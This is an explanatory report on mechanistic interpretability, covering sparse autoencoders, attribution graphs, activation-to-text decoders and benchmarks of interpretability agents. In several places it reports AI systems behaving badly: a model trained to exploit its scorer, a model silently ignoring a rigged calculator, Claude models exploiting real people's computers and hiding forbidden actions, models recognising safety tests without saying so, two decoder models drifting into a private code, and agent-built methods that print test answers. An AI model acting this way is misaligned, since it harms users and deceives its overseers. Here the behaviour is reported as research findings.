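Finding the best weights for a network is also NP-hard in the worst case, but builders settle for weights that are good enough, and they can measure how good those weights are with a score. Analysts can settle for imperfect circuits too, but they have no agreed score, so it is harder for them to know when to stop looking for a better circuit.

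Programs can also solve many large NP-complete problems in practice. Adolfi and colleagues note that the search for a circuit that works on one input can be converted into a standard logic problem for which good programs exist. The same conversion is not available for circuits that must work on all inputs. This matters for safety because a guarantee that a network will never do something must hold for all inputs.

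Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks have a structure that makes the general problem easy. They say the evidence so far "speaks against this", because current methods often give unfaithful or inconsistent circuits. Those failures could be due to immature methods as much as to difficult networks. Adolfi and colleagues also stress that their results should not discourage people from trying, and recommend looking for easier questions whose answers are still useful. Kroll's point about design also applies, since a builder could favour networks for which those questions are easy.

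### Several explanations for one network

Explaining a network's internals requires identifying an algorithm and the parts that carry it out. More than one algorithm or set of parts can fit, even for the staircase lamp.

Suppose the lamp is on whenever the output is above zero, and the network has a third neuron, h₃, that is an exact copy of h₂:

lamp = h₁ − 2h₂ − 2h₃

With both switches up, the output is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, so the lamp is off, as it should be. If an analyst removes only h₂ or only h₃, the output is 0 and the lamp is still off. The network therefore has two smallest circuits, one with h₁ and h₂ and the other with h₁ and h₃. Someone who removes one neuron at a time would conclude that neither h₂ nor h₃ matters.

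The original network, without the copy, has only one circuit but allows two readings of it. In the first, h₁ counts the switches that are up, and the network subtracts 2 when both are. In the second, h₁ shows whether at least one switch is up, h₂ shows whether both are, and the lamp is on for "at least one but not both". Activation patching cannot separate these readings if it uses only values that occur in normal operation. Those values are 0, 1 and 2 for h₁ and 0 and 1 for h₂, and the readings agree on whether the lamp is on in all six combinations. They differ if h₁ is set to 3, which no position of the switches produces, and h₂ is set to 1. The first reading then correctly predicts that the lamp is on, while the second predicts that it is off.

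Researchers have met the same problem in language models, where different ways of analysing a model can produce distinct circuits for the same behaviour. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits, and relates it to the Rashomon effect that Breiman described for statistical models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites research in which the circuits changed markedly when the team only paraphrased the prompts, and a finding that common measures of a circuit's faithfulness depend on how researchers set up the evaluation.

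Having several explanations does no harm if they all make the same predictions about the cases that matter. Anyone who only wants to know when the lamp will be on can use either explanation. But having more than one is a serious problem for someone who wants to remove a behaviour. In the network with the copy, disabling h₂ alone changes nothing, and the analyst has to disable either h₁ or both h₂ and h₃. Adolfi and colleagues proved that it is also intractable to find a small set of neurons that includes at least one from every sufficient circuit.

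## Which steps of analysis have been automated

Software now does most of the mathematics of building a network. Engineers once derived the formulas for back-propagation by hand, and had to start again whenever they changed the design. Automatic differentiation now handles back-propagation for any design. In PyTorch, one training step takes about five lines of code, and the same lines can train the staircase-lamp network or a small language model.

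Analysis has no single all-purpose procedure. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into splitting a network into parts, describing the parts and checking the descriptions. Researchers have automated much of the labour in several steps, and each needs different software.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Locate components | Prompts that produce a behaviour, and altered prompts that don't | A circuit |
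| Split activity | Internal activity recorded over a large body of text | A dictionary of features |
| Label features | Passages on which a feature is active | A short description |
| Link features | One prompt and a dictionary | A graph of influences |
| Translate activity | The activity at one token | A few paragraphs of text |

### Locating components

The team that found the 26 name-completing heads in GPT-2 small designed its patching experiments by hand. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with a program called ACDC. It treats the network as components joined by connections and works back from the output, replacing the value carried by one connection at a time with its value from an altered prompt. If this changes the network's predictions by less than a threshold, the program permanently removes the connection.

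One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a later year. The program kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 connections, all of which people had already identified by hand.

The result can depend on the order of the tests. In the lamp network with a copied neuron, the program would remove whichever copy it tested first and keep the other, so an analyst would see only one of the two possible circuits.

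Testing 32,000 connections one by one also takes about 32,000 runs of the network. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, using the same slopes that training uses:

estimated effect = (value from altered prompt − original value) × slope of the output

Attribution patching takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass. It assumes that the output changes in a straight line, so it can miss the effect of a neuron that is switched off. With both lamp switches down, the weighted sum going into h₂ is −1, and h₂ stays at zero if that sum changes slightly. The slope is zero, so the estimated effect is zero too. But replacing the −1 with 1, its value when both switches are up, changes the output by −2. Despite such errors, Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Conmy found later in 2023 that attribution patching was better overall than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had found by hand.

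A person still has to choose the behaviour, write both sets of prompts and set the threshold. The person must then work out what the 68 connections do, since the program only reports which ones matter.

### Splitting activity into features

Many components are hard to describe because they seem to respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons spreads each feature over several neurons and uses each neuron for several features. If only a few features are active at a time, it may be possible to separate the features.

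A sparse autoencoder is a second network that attempts this. Let x be the list of numbers that represents one token inside a language model. The autoencoder has a dictionary of m features, usually many more than there are numbers in x. It calculates how active each feature is,

fᵢ = max(0, cᵢ + weighted sum of x)

and uses the results to rebuild x:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Here dᵢ is the pattern of activity that stands for feature i, scaled to length 1. Training adjusts the weights, the constants and the patterns to minimise the average of

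|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, with weight λ, which pushes most of the f's to zero. The method needs no labelled examples, so it can run on billions of tokens.

The penalty on feature activity also distorts the result. Suppose x contains a single feature with a true strength of 3, and λ is 1. Setting f to 3 gives no error but a penalty of 3. Setting it to 2.5 gives a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 2.5, for a lower total of 2.75, so the autoencoder underestimates the feature. If the true strength is 0.4, the total is lowest at f = 0, and the feature disappears. Later designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the most active features instead of penalising activity, but they still leave out any features beyond that number.

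To measure how much is missing, researchers replace x with x̂ inside the language model and see how much worse it gets at predicting the next token. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a single state-of-the-art autoencoder typically reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit across several layers requires several autoencoders, which may degrade the model further.

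Published scores made the loss look small. Suppose a model's prediction error is normally 2.0, but 2.5 with the autoencoder and 12 with x replaced by zeros. The autoencoder then "recovers" (12 − 2.5) / (12 − 2), or 95%, of the performance. But reducing the error from 2.5 to 2.0 can take far more training than reducing it from 12 to 2.5, because each further improvement is harder to get. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who replied to Bushnaq, agreed that such scores are misleadingly high. Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, also agreed but warned that converting errors into computing power is difficult. He guessed that sparse autoencoders could be useful anyway.

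### Disappointing results and a return to neurons

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tested that guess by trying to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including kinds absent from the training examples. Detectors built on autoencoder features did worse than a linear probe, which is essentially a logistic regression on the raw activity. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the team's 2025 report, whose title includes "Negative Results" and "Deprioritising SAE Research".

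The probe had an advantage because researchers gave it labelled examples of harmful requests. Autoencoders should be more useful when nobody knows what to look for. An experiment at Anthropic tested this on a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting the scoring system. The autoencoder didn't reliably help an AI auditor find the cause of the model's behaviour, whichever tools it was combined with. Earlier researchers had succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, but an outside auditor may not have those documents.

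Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation and that researchers should study a network's own neurons. The evidence comes partly from InceptionV1, the classifier with the curve detectors. Almost no neuron in its last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata counts 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer as easily interpretable in a version with the same size and training data, but with design changes that had become standard for other reasons.

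If this is right, much of the opacity in early image classifiers was an accidental result of their design, which would support the critics who blame a lack of careful analysis. Cammarata extends the claim to most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters, but calls the essay a working hypothesis. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire.

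*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a more modest test from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used single neurons to detect harmful text. It chose them by what activates them and what they add to the output. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Using neurons requires no additional training, unlike using an autoencoder.

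Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This finding is useful to anyone who relies on these methods, and it doesn't require a complete account of the model.

### Labelling features

Networks have too many neurons or dictionary features for people to describe by hand. In 2023, a team at OpenAI that included Cammarata automated the task with GPT-4, which read passages on which a neuron in GPT-2 XL was active and wrote a description of the neuron. In a separate step, GPT-4 received only the description and predicted how active the neuron would be at each token of other text. The description's score was essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

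The team labelled all 307,200 neurons this way. Most of the descriptions scored poorly, and just over 1,000, or about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more. The experiment could not determine whether scores were low because GPT-4 wrote bad descriptions or because the neurons had no short description.

A description can also score highly despite a mistake. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "tornado" mode. Suppose the description is just "Colorado" and the neuron's activity on four tokens is as follows.

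| | in | Colorado | a | tornado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Prediction from "Colorado" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.97, although the description omits one of the neuron's two roles. In ordinary text, where mentions of tornadoes are much rarer than one word in four, the correlation would be even closer to 1.

Simulating every token also takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source program that labels autoencoder features and offers five other ways to score the labels. In one of them, detection, a language model uses the label to pick out the passages on which the feature is active. Detection takes less compute, but labels that are too broad can still score well. Suppose a feature responds only to rabbits, and its label is "animals". If the test has 50 passages about rabbits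 and 50 random ones, two of which mention other animals, a model using the label would classify 98 of the 100 correctly.

Testing a label on new text can expose this kind of mistake. For example, a language model given the label "animals" could write a sentence about a horse and check whether the feature responds. Tigges and colleagues, who work for Goodfire, use such a test to evaluate descriptions of neurons written by AI agents. They also use detection, simulation and a test of whether a description can distinguish a neuron's different roles. They conclude that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

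Software now does nearly all the reading and writing in the labelling step. People decide which tests a label must pass. That choice matters a lot if the label is for a safety check, because rare behaviour hardly affects the score.

### Linking features into a graph

Tracing how a model gets from a prompt to an answer takes more than labels for separate features. An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on one prompt. Software estimates each link by multiplying a feature's activity by the slope of the thing it influences with respect to that feature. In the lamp network with both switches up, h₁ contributes 2 × 1 = 2 to the output and h₂ contributes 1 × (−2) = −2, so the output is 0. With one switch up, h₁ contributes 1 and h₂ contributes nothing. Each graph is correct for its own input, but an analyst needs both to see that h₂ cancels h₁ only when both switches are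 up.

Anthropic used such graphs to trace the addition and the rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a later use, from before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. The company gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was active before the model called the calculator, and it outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the calculator's output. The model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the calculator.

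The software draws the graph, but people have to group its features, work out what the links mean and test their explanation by changing something. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows how much of this manual work remains. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but adding a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer reduced its accuracy to 48.1%, about chance.

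The researchers considered several explanations, including that the harmful context had changed which answer the model represented as true. They traced the drop in accuracy to attention. Features for harm in the earlier text combined with a refusal feature at the current token to reduce attention to the right answer. Suppressing that refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, which is strong evidence that it was a main cause. The result covers one narrow behaviour, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like preliminary findings at a lab meeting. The autoencoder-style features were useful here because the researchers already had a precise question.

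### Translating activity into text

Some newer tools use a language model to describe internal activity directly, without using features or graphs. *LatentQA* trains one model, the decoder, to answer open-ended questions about another model's activity. The training examples come from conversations with a known property, for instance one where someone has told a chatbot to work quantum mechanics into its next reply. A question about that reply then has a known answer, which the decoder learns to give from the chatbot's activity alone.

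Researchers call such decoders activation oracles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own and found that slightly rewording a question could shift the scores by 10 percentage points. The decoders also confidently made up answers. A question can suggest its own answer, so it is hard to tell whether a decoder has read the activity or guessed.

Their natural language autoencoder needs no questions. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The first receives the activity x at one token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild x. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that lead to small errors, and improves the second at rebuilding. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

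score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error when always guessing the mean)

The finished systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation was still missing from the descriptions.

A description can score well even if people can't understand it. In some early experiments, the descriptions turned into gibberish while the score went up, because the two models had in effect developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both models on readable summaries. That training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. To check for a hidden code in the final system, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

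The descriptions have helped to find a real fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the question. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

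The team could also change the model's behaviour by editing a description. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description of a planned rhyme, then added the resulting change in activity to the model. Its line then ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", though this worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

However, the descriptions contain many false statements. One description of a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. An analyst can read the prompt to check claims about its contents, but not claims about what the model has concluded. The describing model might also infer things from the original model's activity that the original model never inferred.

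This matters most for one of the main uses, detecting whether a model recognises a safety test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any description referred to a test. By this measure, the model showed recognition in more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 it never mentioned it. Two of 50 real coding sessions (4%) were also counted, and both were about designing tests. Making the test questions more realistic tended to lower the measure. The measure therefore varies as it should, but a figure of 20% doesn't mean that the model recognises the test 20% of the time.

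The method also takes a lot of compute and reading. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce about five million tokens of text, which a person or a model would then have to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using the descriptions to form hypotheses, then testing them with slower methods such as attribution graphs.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) presents a system that writes example passages that should strongly activate a given pattern, instead of describing the pattern. This makes the output easier to check, because anyone can run the original model on a passage and measure whether it activates the pattern. The passages activated 89% of autoencoder features that the system had not trained on, and they matched new patterns of activity better than passages found by searching existing text.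 A person or another model still has to work out what the passages have in common, and the resulting label can still be too broad.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of explaining networks completely. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

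A complete account of how a model works has proven difficult to produce, while translating its activity into text is going better. Safety staff need answers now because Claude models have exploited the computer systems of real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to each incident. Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites a finding by OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

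Anthropic now uses monitors based on text-translation tools on its deployed models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That caution is reasonable, given the false claims and missing variation in the tools' descriptions.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure its progress. In a talk on the decision, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda's first example is Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested.

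These decisions are some evidence against the view that networks stay opaque only because too few people analyse them. Two of the best-equipped teams worked on complete explanations for years and then chose narrower goals. Neither team proved that complete explanations are impossible, and urgent safety problems would have drawn staff away from a slow project even if it had been going well.

### Explanations for a computer to use

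The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is still pursuing the ambitious goal in a different form. It wants a computer to find explanations and make predictions from them, so the explanations can be too long for anyone to read. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, who has returned as its executive director, sets out the plan in *Returning to ARC* (2026).

In ARC's sense, an explanation makes it possible to calculate how a network will behave without running it on examples. Suppose a network sounds an alarm only when 30 switches are all up, and each switch is up half the time. The alarm sounds in about one in a billion cases. A million test runs would almost certainly not trigger it, but anyone who knows the rule can calculate this probability by raising ½ to the 30th power. They can also use the rule to calculate that if each switch were up 90% of the time, the alarm would sound in about 4% of cases.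 A model that behaves well in training but badly in rare situations poses the same problem on a much larger scale.

This definition gives analysts a score they have lacked, because they can check a calculated estimate against the measured behaviour. A program could in principle use that score to improve explanations by gradient descent, as training improves weights. ARC hopes to use the resulting predictions to train models to behave well in situations that never arise in training.

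Christiano says the plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. Mathematicians and physicists mostly work on this assumption, and when an experiment with billiard balls or prime numbers surprises them, they nearly always explain it eventually. Christiano thinks this bet is very likely to succeed.

The second bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. Christiano gives it less than even odds. Training finds networks far more complex than anything mathematicians have explained by hand, and the hardness results for finding circuits suggest that no fast method will work for every network. ARC would need a fast method that works for the networks training produces.

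Christiano concedes that nobody can yet calculate how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems by analysing how the model works, though anyone can measure the rate by testing it. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and expects that if the approach fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. ARC's researchers already use AI extensively in their technical work, and ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of the rest as possible.

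## How well AI agents analyse networks

An interpretability agent is an AI system that plans experiments on a network, runs them and writes an explanation of what it finds. Other tools for automated analysis mostly leave a person to decide what to test next. Reliable agents would greatly ease the shortage of analysts, because a laboratory could run thousands of them at once.

### The loop on one component

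In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built an agent that explains a circuit one component at a time. In their worked example, a small transformer reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a, it gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The agent has to work out this rule, starting with a few inputs and outputs and the names of two components that matter, a feed-forward layer and an attention head.

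Running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent analysed the feed-forward layer like this:

1. **Observe.** It wrote code to record the layer's output for different letters. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the output for other letters, which were all within 0.07 of each other.
2. **Form a hypothesis.** It proposed that the layer signals whether the current letter is "x".
3. **Intervene.** It replaced the layer's output at an "x" with its output at a "c". This produced about 97% of the change that the hypothesis predicted, and the reverse replacement produced about 99%.
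4. **Revise or accept.** The agent accepted the hypothesis. If the test had failed, it would have returned to step 2 with a note of what it had ruled out. It can try up to three hypotheses per component.

The attention head then averages the layer's signal over the letters so far. For c, x, a, the signals are 0, 1 and 0, and the running averages are 0, 1/2 and 1/3.

The third step matters most, because a component can track a property that the network never uses, as the spare lamp neuron did.

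### Repeating published analyses

One way to test an agent is to give it a circuit that people have already explained. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this with six published analyses. One covered the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences about Mary and John. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components but not their roles. It made about 14 tool calls per component, then grouped the components with similar roles. GPT-5 matched the agent's explanations to those in the papers.

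The agent's explanations came fairly close to the human ones but rarely matched them completely. A much simpler system, which wrote its explanation in a single pass from a fixed batch of experimental results, did about as well. Planning its own experiments therefore gave the agent no consistent advantage on this test.

Haklay and colleagues think the test is partly to blame, because the model may have learned the answers in training. When they asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit, it listed heads by number and described their roles without running any experiments. During the study it had never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper, so the recall was easy to miss. For some other circuits, it could guess a plausible mechanism from the kind of task alone.

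To test whether the agent used its evidence, the team mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until the scrambled share passed 70%, then dropped substantially. An agent answering only from memory would have done equally well with any mixture, so this one must have relied on the results to some extent. Its steady accuracy at lower noise levels is harder to interpret, since it could have filled the gaps from memory or found the real pattern despite the noise.

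The human answers were not always right either. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, researchers had labelled one head a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. That is far above chance, so the label is partly accurate, but a grader who relied on it would have marked the agent down for a correct observation. Several heads in another circuit also did not consistently behave as their published description implies.

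### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The researchers swap the weights that determine where the heads attend, and separately the weights that determine what they pass on. They define the distance between the two heads as the average change in the predictions.

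A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. For each head, let a be its average distance to the rest of its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Then

score = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A head with a = 0.20 and b = 0.25 scores 0.2. The highest score is 1, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

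The team applied this test to five of the six tasks. Random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the published human groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, better than random on every task but worse than the human ones. The agent's results varied a lot between runs. Its best run on one task scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the human grouping, so the test could help researchers choose among an agent's attempts.

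However, it only checks which heads belong together, so an agent that groups them perfectly but describes every group wrongly would still get full marks.

### Circuits with known answers

Khan and colleagues avoided both recall and doubtful labels by using 84 small transformers with known mechanisms. Other researchers had built these transformers to follow short programs, such as counting or sorting, and then retrained them so that their weights looked more natural. The circuits have 163 components in total, each with one of five roles, such as detecting a property of a single token or summarising several positions.

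| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component roles identified | 79% | 76% | 74% | 67% |
| Score for written descriptions | 58% | 59% | 46% | 25% |
| Tasks identified | 75% | 83% | 63% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 93% | 80% | 52% | 62% |

The scores for roles are less impressive than they look, because always guessing the most common role for each kind of component would be right 64% of the time without any experiments. Of the 120 feed-forward layers, 72 have the same role, as do 32 of the 43 attention heads, so this guess would be right for 104 of the 163 components. The written descriptions are a harder test, and the best models scored below 60% on them.

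An agent can also identify some tasks from the example inputs and outputs alone. The team gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without the fixed sequence of steps. Claude Code identified as many tasks as the specialised agent, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases and never loaded it in four.

Most failures came during validation. The three commercial models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but often failed to test them properly. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code nearly always ran, but its tests more often missed part of the hypothesis. In one case, an agent suggested that a layer detected spam by combining information from earlier tokens, then planned a test that didn't check whether earlier tokens mattered.

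Khan and colleagues also tested the models on a more realistic circuit, made up of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The circuit was published after the models' reported training cut-offs, so they were unlikely to have memorised it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly, GPT-5.4 six and Gemini 3.1 Pro only one. Gemini often treated activity that only correlated with the answer as a cause of it. It had been the best model at identifying tasks in the artificial circuits, so a high score on those may not predict success on ordinary networks.

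### Searching 131,072 features

In both of those studies, the agents received the relevant components in advance. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), they had to find them. Each of the 20 tasks names a concept, such as Portuguese text, and the agent must find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google language model. The agent writes its own test sentences and sees how strongly features respond to them.

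The researchers compared each agent's choice with a reference feature chosen by experts, using three scores:

- **Rank** measures how prominent the feature is among all features on texts that express the concept. The expert's feature scores 100 by definition. If it ranks 10th on average and the agent's ranks 30th, the agent scores 50.
- **Selectivity** measures whether the feature responds more to the concept than to similar texts, such as an English passage about Portuguese. It is 100 × (2 × AUC − 1), so random guessing scores 0.
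- **Steering** measures whether adding the feature's pattern to the model's activity brings out the concept, for instance by making the model reply in Portuguese. An AI judge rates the replies from 0 to 4. A rise from 0.4 to 1.6 over the stronger of two controls scores 30.

The overall score is the average of the three.

| | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
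| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 |

The other six agents scored between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. They ran on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 led Claude Opus 5 by less than its own score varied between runs.

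The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that detect a concept, but much worse at finding ones that produce it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, explains why being good at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee being good at the other. A feature may predict the sentiment of a text, help to steer sentiment or play a part in the model's own decision about sentiment, and each claim needs a different test. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the agents, because their search tool showed only how active features were and they had to choose without trying any steering. Some of the expert features came from public collections of features already used for steering.

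Even so, some mistakes were plainly the agents' own. On the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 measured a feature's activity as 3.81 on a Portuguese sentence and 4.50 on its English translation. It misread this result and submitted the feature anyway, scoring 14 out of 100 on the task. The same model interpreted a similar test correctly when looking for a feature for cats. It found one with an activity of 33 on sentences about cats, then measured 44 on "Copycat killer" and 25 on "Catalytic converter". It correctly concluded that the feature responded to the letters "cat" and rejected it.

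### What newer models can do

Newer versions have replaced Claude Opus 4.1, all four models that Khan and colleagues tested, and at least six of the ten models in the feature search (the three Claude models, Kimi K3, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol). The exact scores are therefore out of date, but the flaws in the tests are still relevant.

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra could look at 17,253 raw weights, without any tools, and name the computer game a network had learned to play. Goedecke (2026) replied in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a person could do this too. Three lines of code turn the first layer's weights into a map of the board. For Breakout, the map shows the paddle's row at the bottom.

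Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), at the Alan Turing Institute, tested the claim further in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in all 12 attempts, and did no better than chance when the team shuffled the weights. The researchers then trained networks on three games of their own. Astra recovered the layout of the boards but mostly missed how the games worked. It found all nine holes in a Whac-A-Mole network and named the game, but its answer had the player hitting a mole by stepping on it, when hitting takes a separate action.

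They also asked Astra which of two small language models had been poisoned to produce gibberish after a trigger word. Astra could read the weights as text but couldn't run code. It was right 10 times out of 10 when the poison was present throughout training, and 7 times out of 10 when it was added at the end. Random guessing would get at least seven right 17% of the time. Astra never identified the trigger or the gibberish, so a safety team still wouldn't have known what to look for.

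The models did much better on a network that Astra had written to play Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra each translated it into an ordinary program within minutes, without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. The translation worked because Astra had planned a strategy and encoded it in a few large weights, whereas training a network of the same design gives nearly every weight a small value.

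Not every task has such a strategy. Astra's hand-written networks for recognising digits were right only 50% of the time. Comparing each image with the average image for each digit gives 82%, and training a network of the same size gives 97%. Agents can recover a simple program from a network that contains one, but their success in doing so is little evidence that trained networks contain such programs.

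Giving agents tools for looking inside a network doesn't always help them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, activation oracles, which are decoders that answer questions about a model's activity, have not clearly helped agents. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an agent that looks for biases planted in models for clinical use. All three internal tools helped it find racial biases, but steering made it worse at finding biases about age.

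### Agents that design readable models

Agents can also build simple models to use in place of a network, as Rudin recommends. Claude Opus 5 built accurate baselines for published networks, but many were hard to read. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked agents for readability as well as accuracy. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex repeatedly redesigned regression methods for data in tables. The researchers scored each design on its accuracy across 65 datasets and on whether another language model could answer questions about the fitted model from its printed description. Given y = 2.98a + 1.97b + 0.03c + 0.01, that language model might have to predict y for a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0, which is 5.97. This test is close to what Lipton calls simulatability, except that the reader is an AI model.

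TabPFN, a large pretrained network, was the most accurate existing method, but the reader could answer only 17% of questions about it. The reader could answer 69% of questions about ordinary linear regression, which was much less accurate. HingeEBM, one of the agents' designs, was nearly as accurate as TabPFN, and the reader could answer 71% of questions about it. When four data-analysis agents could use the new methods, their scores on a set of questions with expert answers rose by between 8% and 73%, and the weakest agents gained the most.

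Some designs printed answers to the test questions in their descriptions. The researchers detected this cheating with 157 new questions that the designing agents had not seen. HingeEBM has a subtler problem, because it prints a simplified equation but predicts with a more detailed model. A reader therefore needs to know how closely the equation matches the model's predictions. Singh and colleagues also leave open whether people would find the descriptions as easy to use as AI models do.

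### Who checks the explanations

Agents can write explanations much faster than people can check them. *DECODE* (2026) calls manual inspection infeasible for typical dictionaries of 16,384 to 262,144 features. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work, to check the 131,072 features in the search task. Checking features one at a time would also miss some faults. *DECODE* describes pairs of features that divide mathematical terms between them arbitrarily, a fault that appears only when someone compares the two, because each looks sensible alone.

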